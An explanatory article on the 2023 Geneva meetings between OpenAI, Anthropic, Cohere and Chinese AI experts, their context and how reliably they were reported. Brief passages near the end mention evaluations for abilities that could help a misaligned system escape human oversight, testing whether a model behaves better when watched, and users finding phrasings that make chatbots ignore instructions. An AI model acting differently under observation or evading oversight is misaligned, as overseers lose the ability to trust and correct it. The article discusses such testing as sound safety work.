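# The 2023 Geneva meetings between Western AI companies and Chinese AI experts

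## What were the Geneva meetings, and what was happening in 2023?

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from three Western artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other state-backed institutions, whose staff are not necessarily government officials. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm that specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the meetings. Participants said they wanted to find a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely, and one said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. The meetings became public only on 11 January 2024, when the Financial Times reported them, citing unnamed sources. Other newspapers relayed the story, including Il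 Sole 24 Ore, in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, and The Asia Business Daily, in *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

### The companies and the university

All three companies develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI, in San Francisco, was the best known because of ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft held a 49% stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm by the end of 2023. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes the chatbot Claude; former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Cohere is a Canadian company based in Toronto that sells its models mainly to businesses. Several newspapers wrongly called all three firms American. Cohen (2024) more accurately referred to American and Canadian organisations in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*.

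Tsinghua is China's leading university for science and engineering and is close to the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), explains that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior Communist Party figures, and that university presidents are generally party officials. Three people at Tsinghua illustrate the connection. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre that has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Neither Il Sole 24 Ore nor The Asia Business Daily names anyone from Tsinghua who went to Geneva, so these three may not have taken part.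 But their positions show why a foreign company that wanted its views to reach Beijing could be interested in talking to Tsinghua academics.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part, and call official talks between governments Track I. American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. These were separate from the company meetings held there in 2023.

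Track II talks are unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments, often with the governments' knowledge. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by senior computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in China. The group first met in October 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) reports that the group's members issued joint declarations on misinformation, terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and humans losing control of AI.

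Track 1.5 talks fall between the two because they are unofficial but include some serving officials. An example would be a university seminar on military AI where professors and retired officers from both countries do most of the talking, and one serving diplomat from each foreign ministry joins in a personal capacity.

The newspapers that relayed the Geneva story mention company staff, academics and experts from state-backed institutions, but no serving officials. It is therefore natural to call the meetings Track II, unless some of the Chinese experts also held government posts.

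### Why both countries could discuss AI safety

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It differs from AI security, which protects the systems themselves from attack, but Chinese uses the same word for both. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies the field, translates the Chinese term as "AI safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree that "AI safety" matters while one was thinking of keeping models under human control and the other of stopping hackers from stealing data.

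Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In some Chinese and Western usage, it also means making the system conform to a society's laws and norms. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory built an alignment test called FLAMES that covers harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony. This broader meaning is relevant to the Geneva meetings because Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) mentioned plans for further talks on aligning AI with legal codes, social norms and values.

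By the time of the first meeting, prominent people in both the United States and China had publicly endorsed the same warning about AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among the signatories. TechNode (2023) identified three Chinese experts who had also signed: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan from Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

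Seven weeks later, on 18 July, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. It invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi as briefers, according to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* summarises what they said. Clark warned that a system that helps people understand biology might also help them build biological weapons, and that developers cannot foresee every use of what they release. He asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems, and welcomed the emphasis on testing in policy proposals from the European Union, China and the United States. Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision on the use of nuclear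 weapons. Zhang Jun, who spoke for China, told technology companies to avoid developing technology that could have serious negative consequences. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who spoke for the United States, said that President Biden had met leading AI companies in May to stress that they were responsible for making their systems safe.

Chinese officials were also regulating AI themselves. They had introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and in the summer of 2023 they turned to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China published its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, compared the final text with an April draft and found that the regulators had softened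 several duties for companies and added language supporting innovation.

The regulators' main concern, however, differed from that of the scientists who had signed the extinction statement. According to Singer and colleagues, the safety assessments in the 2023 rules mostly served to prevent politically sensitive content. Concern about catastrophic risks was also growing, mainly among researchers. Concordia AI counted papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. These averaged 6 a month over the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six. So in 2023 a Western company could have a technical conversation about such risks with Chinese specialists, even though the Chinese leadership had other priorities.

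### Why contact was awkward

The main obstacle was the contest over computer chips. Companies train large AI models on advanced chips, many of them American designs, and the United States had decided to keep the best of these from China. It used export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and the transfer of some technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad set on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to export certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts to China, and Americans needed one to help certain Chinese factories make chips. Bureau officials justified the controls by pointing to China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own citizens, and mentioned its ambition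 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

A year later they tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, dated 17 October 2023, changed the test for a restricted chip. The new test no longer considered interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. It restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. The bureau also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, so that Chinese firms could not buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. These chip rules took effect on 16 November.

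Neither announcement restricted conversations about AI safety. But Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, defended the 2023 rules as a response to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use. If American officials saw Chinese civilian research as potentially useful to the military, an American company would have had good reason to be careful about what its staff told researchers at Chinese state-backed institutions.

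The Chinese side was suspicious too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The chip controls gave them reason to, since the United States was proposing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to slow China's progress in building it.

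The two governments also disagreed about what counted as a misuse of AI. At the Security Council meeting in July, China's representative said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the American representative warned against using it to censor or repress people (Global News, *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI*, 2023). Five days earlier, China had published its generative-AI rules, which included checks for politically sensitive content.

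### The Bletchley summit and the Woodside meeting

In November 2023 both governments discussed the dangers of AI in public, first at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. Britain had invited China despite considerable controversy, and Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a stronger voice. On the first day 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union (UK government, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy. They also recognised, as Singer and colleagues note, that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. China had set out its own position a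 few weeks earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

Later that month, after both Geneva meetings had taken place, Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times describes this as the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI. The presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on the subject, which led to the official talks of May 2024.

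The timeline below shows the meetings alongside these events. The newspapers give only the month of each Geneva meeting, so it is unclear whether the July meeting came before or after the Security Council session, and whether the participants in October already knew of the tighter chip controls.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States announces broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
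| 30 May 2023 | AI company heads and Chinese academics sign the statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2023 | First Geneva meeting | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| 13 July 2023 | China publishes its generative-AI rules, in force from 15 August | Cyberspace Administration of China; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 18 July 2023 | The UN Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI | UN Security Council |
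| October 2023 | Second Geneva meeting | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens the chip controls | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | UK government |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside | Los Angeles Times; Concordia AI |
| 11 January 2024 | The Financial Times reports the Geneva meetings | The Asia Business Daily |

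## How do we know about the meetings, and how reliable is the account?

Almost everything publicly known about the Geneva meetings comes from a Financial Times article of 11 January 2024. The original was not available, so this account relies on newspapers that relayed it. The fullest retelling is *Μυστική διπλωματία ΗΠΑ-Κίνας για την ασφάλεια στην AI* (2024), which the Greek news site in.gr published a day later. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business daily, adds that the Financial Times based its story on several people with knowledge of the facts.

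Greek, Italian, Indian and Korean outlets all give the same two months, the same city and the same three companies, so those details were almost certainly in the original Financial Times article. Their agreement is not evidence that the details are true, because they were all repeating that article. This is easy to miss in The Asia Business Daily, which credits only "major foreign media" and gives the impression that several newsrooms had the story. Trivium China's *Subbing in industry* (2024), a specialist newsletter item from 13 January, credits the Financial Times alone.

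### Who said what

Only one person, Shaikh Group chief executive Salman Shaikh, and one institution made statements on the record. Shaikh said his group had seen an opportunity to bring together important American and Chinese figures working on AI, mainly to draw attention to the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that come with the global spread of AI models. He thought this could lead to joint scientific work and eventually to global safety standards for models.

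Shaikh's statement is the best single piece of evidence for the meetings, because he was in a position to know about them and he spoke on the record. But in the words in.gr quotes, he doesn't identify any company or Chinese institution, or say when or where anyone met. As head of the firm that convened the talks, he also had an interest in making them look worthwhile.

The Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and was ready for exchanges and practical cooperation with various parties. The statement neither confirms nor denies the meetings, and the embassy could have given it to any journalist who asked about AI policy.

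Firstpost reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua University all declined to comment. Any of them could have denied the story if it was badly wrong, so their silence supports it, but only slightly, because companies often refuse to discuss private meetings.

Everything else comes from people who are unnamed in the retellings, and some of their claims have better support than others. Several people knew about the meetings, and more than one participant described their purpose. The claims that governments knew about the meetings and that more were planned both come from one person, a "negotiator" who was present. The same negotiator is in.gr's source for linking the plans for more talks to the success of the first two.

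None of the retellings identifies the negotiator's employer. Someone from the Shaikh Group might have briefed the officials personally, while a scientist from one of the companies might only have heard about the briefing from a colleague.

The table groups the main claims by who made them. The last group lists details missing from the four fullest retellings, by in.gr, Il Sole 24 Ore, Firstpost and The Asia Business Daily. The original article may contain something that all four left out, but if it had named an attendee, at least one of them would probably have repeated the name.

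| Claim or detail | Who said it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| **On the record** | | |
| The Shaikh Group brought together Americans and Chinese working on AI | Salman Shaikh, its chief executive | in.gr |
| China supports discussion of AI governance and is ready to cooperate | Chinese embassy in London | in.gr; first half also in Il Sole 24 Ore |
| **From unnamed people** | | |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 | Several people with knowledge of the facts | Il Sole 24 Ore |
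| The aim was a scientific path to safer advanced AI | Participants | Il Sole 24 Ore; in.gr |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part | People involved in the talks | in.gr |
| American, British and Chinese officials knew of the meetings | One negotiator who was present | Il Sole 24 Ore; in.gr |
| Participants planned further talks | The same negotiator | in.gr |
| **Not reported** | | |
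| Names and number of the attendees | Nobody | – |
| Which state-backed institutions took part besides Tsinghua | Nobody | – |
| Who paid for the meetings | Nobody | – |
| Exact dates and venue | Nobody | – |
| Minutes, an agenda or a joint statement | Nobody | – |

Missing names and minutes are normal for talks of this kind. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a report by the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America. Sacks had taken part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. She said people could be more candid there because they didn't have to reach a consensus that would become public. The lack of documents from Geneva is therefore no reason to suspect that the participants were hiding something unusual, but it leaves nothing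 in writing to check their recollections against.

### How the story changed in retelling

Many of the mistakes in the retellings concern who took part. Il Sole 24 Ore called the meetings a "secret summit between US and Chinese companies" in its headline, although the only Chinese participants its article mentioned were Tsinghua and other state institutions. Firstpost opened with collaboration between "Chinese and American tech companies" but noted further down that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three large Chinese technology companies that develop AI, had stayed away. Their absence matters because the Western companies were talking to academics and institute staff, who could not promise anything on behalf of China's main developers.

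Il Sole 24 Ore, in.gr and The Asia Business Daily were among the newspapers that wrongly described Cohere as American. DailyAI, an AI news site, made the same mistake when it described the three companies as "representing the US". More seriously, that phrase implies that the companies spoke for the country, but the talks were unofficial. A subheading in the in.gr article named Inflection, another American AI developer, instead of Anthropic, although the article's first sentence had the right name.

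Some errors probably came from careless paraphrasing. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled*, an item generated automatically from a news feed, refers to experts from North American AI groups "including" representatives of Tsinghua, which wrongly implies that the Chinese university is one of those groups. Firstpost published almost the same sentence but described the North American experts as holding discussions "with" Tsinghua.

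The Ben's Bites newsletter item *Secret talks among US companies and Chinese experts on AI safety* lists Google DeepMind among the Chinese companies that did not participate. DeepMind is a British-based laboratory owned by Google. It was absent, so the writer seems to have combined two true statements into a false one.

Two other errors in the same newsletter are more misleading. It dates the meetings to 2022, which would put both before the release of ChatGPT and at least the first before the American chip controls of October 2022. They would then look like an early scientific exchange, when they took place during an open dispute over technology. The newsletter also calls the Chinese participants "Chinese government AI experts", although the fuller retellings mention no serving officials.

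The role of governments also grew in the retelling. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the organisers had briefed officials beforehand, which does not mean that the officials approved. Firstpost wrote that the meetings had received their "support", and IndraStra that they had taken place with their "knowledge and approval".

Some coverage also overstated the number of meetings. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described the two meetings as a "series of secretive meetings" throughout 2023. When the two governments held their own talks in May 2024, DailyAI's German edition ran the headline *USA und China treffen sich zu einem weiteren "geheimen" KI-Sicherheitsgespräch* (2024), meaning "USA and China meet for another 'secret' AI safety talk". A reader could easily conclude that the companies' meetings were the first round of government negotiations.

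The retellings also disagree about how the meetings related to the UN Security Council session in July and the Bletchley summit in November. According to in.gr, the experts discussed policy proposals that fed into the debates around those two events. The Asia Business Daily says they exchanged opinions on proposals discussed at the events, which suggests that the events influenced the meetings instead. That cannot be literally right for Bletchley, because the summit took place after the second Geneva meeting. The in.gr version fits the dates better, but it doesn't show that anyone at the summit used the proposals.

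Even a direct quotation changed between reports. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes an unnamed source saying that international standards require an agreement among "this group of actors". The Asia Business Daily inserts "(U.S. and China)" to identify the actors. That may be correct, but the speaker could also have meant the companies and institutions in the room, or the leading AI developers, and an agreement among companies is very different from one between two states.

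Cohen's article in the Virginia Star made the talks look more suspicious, largely through his choice of words. He wrote that American companies had been "secretly discussing how to regulate" AI with Chinese experts, and he called Tsinghua "CCP-backed", a reference to the Chinese Communist Party. The claim about regulation has some basis, since in.gr also mentions policy proposals. But participants said the purpose was to make advanced AI safer through scientific work, and someone who read only Cohen's opening would probably think the companies were negotiating American regulation with the party.

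Several of these errors make the meetings look bigger or more official than the evidence supports. Later descriptions of the meetings as a summit, a negotiation or a government back channel therefore need their own sources.

### The search for other evidence

No independent confirmation of the meetings turned up. A search for the Shaikh Group by name returned retellings of the Financial Times story but no page about the meetings from the group itself. The search did not cover the three AI companies' websites or later interviews with their staff, so confirmation may exist there.

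Lists of unofficial dialogues might also help confirm the meetings. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. It is unclear whether that count includes the Geneva meetings. Even if it does, it would confirm them only if Concordia AI had learned of them from a source other than the Financial Times, such as a participant.

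Later events make the story more plausible without confirming it. *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes a 2026 meeting in Singapore, organised by the Carnegie Endowment, at which a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to one of the company's models, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic staff had therefore attended private meetings with Chinese experts by then. But the newspaper also relied on unnamed people, and a meeting in 2026 doesn't show what happened in 2023.

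The evidence for the official talks of May 2024 is stronger. The Los Angeles Times based its account on four people who attended, and also interviewed Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan on the record. No official gave a comparable on-the-record account of the 2023 company meetings in the coverage described here.

### What a single report can establish

A newspaper report with several sources can be good evidence for simple facts. Anyone who attended a meeting knows the city, the rough date and which companies sent people, and a reporter can compare several participants' answers. The head of the convening firm also spoke under his own name, and none of the retellings contains a denial. It is therefore very likely that the two meetings took place and that the three companies took part.

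The claim that governments knew is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person, but it is still believable. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that American officials had used Track II dialogues to float ideas for restarting military talks with China after 2022. If White House staff were already using unofficial channels, the organisers of a new one had good reason to tell them about it. However, Beran's example concerned military talks, so it does not confirm that anyone briefed the White House about Geneva.

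It is much harder to judge whether the meetings achieved anything. The negotiator who linked the plans for more talks to the success of the first two had taken part in both. People who have spent time on a dialogue tend to think well of it, and no outsider had a transcript or list of proposals to check that opinion against. The retellings also don't indicate whether any of the unnamed sources were Chinese. If all of them came from the Western side or the convener, the story contains no first-hand account of what the Chinese participants wanted or what they told their colleagues afterwards.

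Claims about influence need even more evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told KPBS that the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons was possible because of years of quiet Track II dialogue. He had taken part in such dialogues, so his opinion also needs some caution. But he spoke under his own name, and historians can compare what participants in those dialogues proposed with what the two presidents agreed. To do the same for Geneva, they would need at least one of the policy proposals the experts discussed there, and none of the retellings reproduces any.

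## Who met in Geneva, and what did they discuss?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to Geneva. Without their names or ranks, it is hard to tell how seriously the companies took the talks. A head of policy could have taken a proposal to the chief executive and then promoted it to governments, while a junior researcher could have compared test methods with a Chinese colleague but not committed the company to anything.

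The Chinese participants are even harder to identify. Some came from Tsinghua and the rest from other "state-backed institutions", which could mean the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory or a policy institute attached to a ministry. A computer scientist from the Shanghai laboratory could have explained how Chinese researchers test models, while staff of a ministry's institute would probably have known more about regulators' plans and would have been more likely to tell regulators about the conversation.

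### The companies that stayed away

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, although all three were building their own language models. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, between the two Geneva meetings, and Tencent presented its Hunyuan model a week later.

Nobody has publicly explained their absence. The convener may not have invited them, or they may have declined. One plausible reason is that few people in Chinese companies were talking about catastrophic risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, notes that academics in both countries had raised concerns about such risks, but industry leaders had done so mainly in the United States. The Chinese signatories of the extinction statement whom TechNode identified were all academics. A convener who wanted Chinese participants already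 interested in the subject would therefore have looked first in universities and institutes.

The same think tank, IAPS, recommends this kind of selection in *International AI safety dialogues*, published on 31 October 2023, too late to guide either Geneva meeting. The paper advises organisers to choose people who will engage constructively, for example because they are keen to work with others on AI safety. This makes for a better conversation but makes agreement less informative. If the organisers invited only people who already worried about advanced AI, the participants' agreement would be weak evidence of what Baidu's managers or Chinese regulators thought.

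Tencent and Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, were on the British government's list of participants for its AI safety summit at Bletchley in November, a few weeks after the second private meeting in Geneva. Tencent was therefore willing to attend a public event on AI safety.

Without these companies, the Chinese side had less to offer. If everyone had agreed that developers should check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, the OpenAI staff could have asked their managers to adopt the rule. The Tsinghua participants could only have recommended it to regulators or to companies they didn't work for.

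Meeting academics also had advantages. University researchers publish much of their work and can discuss it more freely than company staff can. Employees of OpenAI and Baidu would have met as commercial rivals with product plans to protect, and their lawyers might have worried about competition law as well as export controls.

Some academics at Tsinghua also have close ties to the AI industry. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before he joined the university, and Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers of language models, in 2019. If people with such connections went to Geneva, the Western companies could have learned a good deal about Chinese industry without meeting anyone from the three big firms.

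On the Western side, Google DeepMind did not take part, but Firstpost and DailyAI report that it received a briefing. Neither reports who gave the briefing or whether it came before or after the meetings. A briefing beforehand might mean the organisers had hoped DeepMind would come, while one afterwards might have been meant to interest it in a later round. The retellings also don't mention Meta, which released its Llama 2 model in July 2023 for anyone to download, including developers in China. A discussion of how to control models already in circulation would have been incomplete without Meta.

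### How Tsinghua scholars reach policymakers

The Western companies could still have reached Chinese policymakers through Tsinghua. In 2019, for example, Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, chaired an expert committee set up by China's science ministry that published principles for responsible AI governance. Scholars like him comment on draft rules, write reports for officials and meet foreign experts, so an idea from a foreign laboratory can enter a Chinese policy paper even if no official has met the laboratory's staff.

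Later events show how influential these scholars were. China has since created the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the association to years of work by policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea within government until officials adopt it. Carnegie's researchers trace it to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and report that it gave a prominent place to Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. An American company that got to know these three in 2023, in Geneva or elsewhere, would have had contacts among the most important people in Chinese AI safety two years later.

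Tsinghua also had experience with this kind of meeting, since its scholars take part in a long-running Track II dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says the two sides have been able to explore new issues before their governments had fully worked out their positions. Brookings helps run the dialogue and so has reason to praise it, but the point about timing is sensible. In July 2023 neither government had a settled policy on the most capable models, and officials are easier to influence while they are still making up their minds.

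### The Shaikh Group

The group that convened the meetings had no obvious background in AI. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, has led mediation and Track II talks on Syria, the wider Levant, the Gulf and Iran, according to his speaker biography for the Bradford Literature Festival. Normandie pour la Paix, a peace forum in France where Shaikh has spoken, lists the group as a limited company with an address in Limassol, Cyprus.

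Shaikh spent much of his earlier career at the United Nations. He worked for the special representative for children in armed conflict and for the coordinator of the Middle East peace process, and he was political adviser to the Secretary-General's personal representative in Lebanon during the 2006 war. He also directed policy and research in the private office of Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, wife of the then Emir of Qatar. Before founding his group, he ran the Brookings Doha Center. He studied negotiations to resolve conflicts in the region while there, according to Brookings' *Salman Shaikh*.

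News coverage also supports what his own biographies say about his work as a mediator. In October 2013, while he was still at Brookings, Al-Monitor (2013), a news site that covers the Middle East, reported that he was working extensively to bring about a national dialogue between Syrian communities and leading figures. It described him as a British citizen born in Pakistan.

Some of this experience would have been useful in Geneva. A mediator who has worked with Syrian factions knows how to choose participants, keep a meeting confidential, and inform governments without inviting them to take over. But war mediators try to settle a conflict, and they look for representatives who can persuade their own side to accept an agreement. OpenAI and Tsinghua had no conflict to settle, and the professors did not represent China's AI companies.

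The group also depended on its guests for technical knowledge. Company scientists attended the Geneva meetings, whereas a foreign policy think tank might have invited more retired diplomats. Two years later, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, recommended bringing more scientists and industry experts into Track 1.5 and Track II talks with China.

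Shaikh and the participants described the purpose differently. In the statement that Cohen quotes, Shaikh referred to the "wide deployment" of AI models, so his concern covered systems already available to the public. The participants' aim, a scientific path to safer advanced AI, concerned systems that did not exist yet. The two aims are compatible, but a meeting about deployment might discuss how to stop criminals from misusing a chatbot, while one about development might discuss how to tell during training that a model has become dangerous.

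It is not clear how a Middle East mediator came to organise talks about AI, who first had the idea, or who funded them. Someone at one of the companies, a government or a donor could have approached Shaikh. Mediation groups often rely on grants from governments and foundations, and a funder can influence the guest list and the agenda. If a foundation concerned about human extinction paid for the meetings, that would help explain the interest in more advanced AI. If the companies paid, critics could reasonably ask whether they had bought access to Chinese policymakers.

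The biographies from Bradford and Normandy do not mention AI, and a search found no later AI work by the group. The Geneva meetings may have been a single venture outside the group's usual field, or the group may have continued working on AI in private.

### The risks they discussed

The participants described the talks as a chance to discuss the risks of AI, but the published accounts name only two such risks, misinformation and threats to social cohesion. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions existential risks to humanity, but as background and without attributing the topic to any participant. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement in May, so their staff may well have raised such risks, but the published accounts don't confirm it.

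Misinformation was an obvious topic in 2023 because chatbots could write convincing false articles in any language and image generators could produce fake photographs of news events. Social cohesion is a broader concern that can include propaganda setting ethnic or political groups against each other. Both countries soon publicly recognised part of the problem. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists misinformation with cybersecurity and biotechnology among the risks in the Bletchley Declaration.

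The two sides could have found practical common ground in labelling AI-generated content, since American and Chinese engineers could compare ways of marking a fake video without agreeing about politics. Chinese rules in force since January 2023 already required providers to label deepfakes and other synthetic content that could mislead the public. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to the White House, which Cohen mentions in his article. One was to develop ways of telling users when content was AI-generated.

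Agreeing on what counts as misinformation would have been much harder. China's generative-AI rules of July 2023 prohibit false and harmful information, but they also require content to reflect "core socialist values". Regulators could treat a true statement about Chinese politics as a threat to stability. Many Americans distrust the term, and Cohen, who wrote for a conservative news service, referred to "so-called misinformation". A company that agreed to help China reduce "threats to social cohesion" could have been accused of assisting censorship.

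### Safety research and technical cooperation

The participants also wanted to encourage investment in safety research, which could mean money, staff or computing power. In 2023, companies devoted far less of each to safety than to making models more capable. In July, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In November, Andrew Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists issued a statement that, according to The Asia Business Daily, called for 30% of research budgets to go to AI safety. The signatories also wanted international regulators and compulsory registration of advanced systems.

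Competition is a good reason to discuss such spending internationally. A company or country that moves computing power from products to safety may fall behind a rival that doesn't, but if both sides raise their spending together, neither loses ground. The absence of ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu was therefore a serious problem, since their managers would have had to match the American companies' spending. Scientists at Tsinghua and the state institutes could do more about public research grants than about company spending.

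Technical cooperation could mean almost anything from exchanging published papers to building software together. The safest option for the Western companies was probably to discuss how to test models. *Topics for Track IIs*, an IAPS paper on what experts can discuss in such dialogues without leaking sensitive information, includes among the suitable topics model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The paper suggests discussing how to govern evaluations and sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system escape human oversight.

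One such test might check whether a model behaves better when its input suggests that someone is watching. OpenAI could explain the method to a Chinese laboratory, which could then test its own models, and neither would need to show the other its code.

Other topics would have been riskier to discuss. A technique that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or military assistant. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone build one.

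Cooperation may also have been limited to scientists presenting research to one another. IAPS recommends that organisers present technical findings that may be new to some participants, for instance about alignment. It also suggests splitting into working groups when the main group is deadlocked. The coverage does not show whether the Geneva meetings used either method, or whether anyone began a joint project afterwards.

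### Proposals for the Security Council and the British summit

The experts also discussed policy proposals that reportedly contributed to the debates around the UN Security Council meeting of July 2023 and the British summit in November. An unofficial meeting can influence an official one when someone who attended the first speaks at the second or briefs a person who does. The people invited to brief the Security Council, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of a state-backed institution, came from the kinds of organisations that took part in Geneva, but the retellings don't name either man as a participant.

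If the first Geneva meeting came after the Security Council session, its participants could not have influenced that session. The October meeting was better placed to influence the Bletchley summit, which was only weeks away, but British officials had already been preparing the summit for months and had little time to add anything new.

Testing shows how hard it would be to trace any influence from the Geneva talks. Clark asked the Security Council for ways to test AI systems, and at Bletchley a group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release. Both can be explained without the private talks, since Anthropic had publicly argued for outside testing and China was not among the governments that backed the plan.

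The participants may have used the meetings to try out ideas. For example, a Western policy expert might have planned to propose an international register of powerful models, learned in Geneva that the Chinese experts found the idea intrusive, and reworded the proposal before Bletchley. The meetings would then have influenced the debate in a way that the documents would not show.

### Aligning AI with each society's laws and norms

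One negotiator said further talks would cover scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with legal codes and each society's norms and values. This was the most specific plan to come out of Geneva and perhaps the most sensitive.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on the problem at home. In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In October 2023 it published an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution and Anthropic trained a model to follow it. Researchers could in principle repeat the experiment with 1,000 people in Shanghai, and would probably get a different constitution.

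The words "each society" would have made the topic easier to discuss. Participants could agree that a chatbot should respect Canadian law in Canada and Chinese law in China without deciding whether American or Chinese values were better. They could then turn to the technical question of how to make a model follow whichever rules it is given. Research on that question would also have been useful to the Western side, since developers in 2023 still struggled to make models follow any rules reliably. Users regularly found phrasings that made chatbots ignore their instructions.

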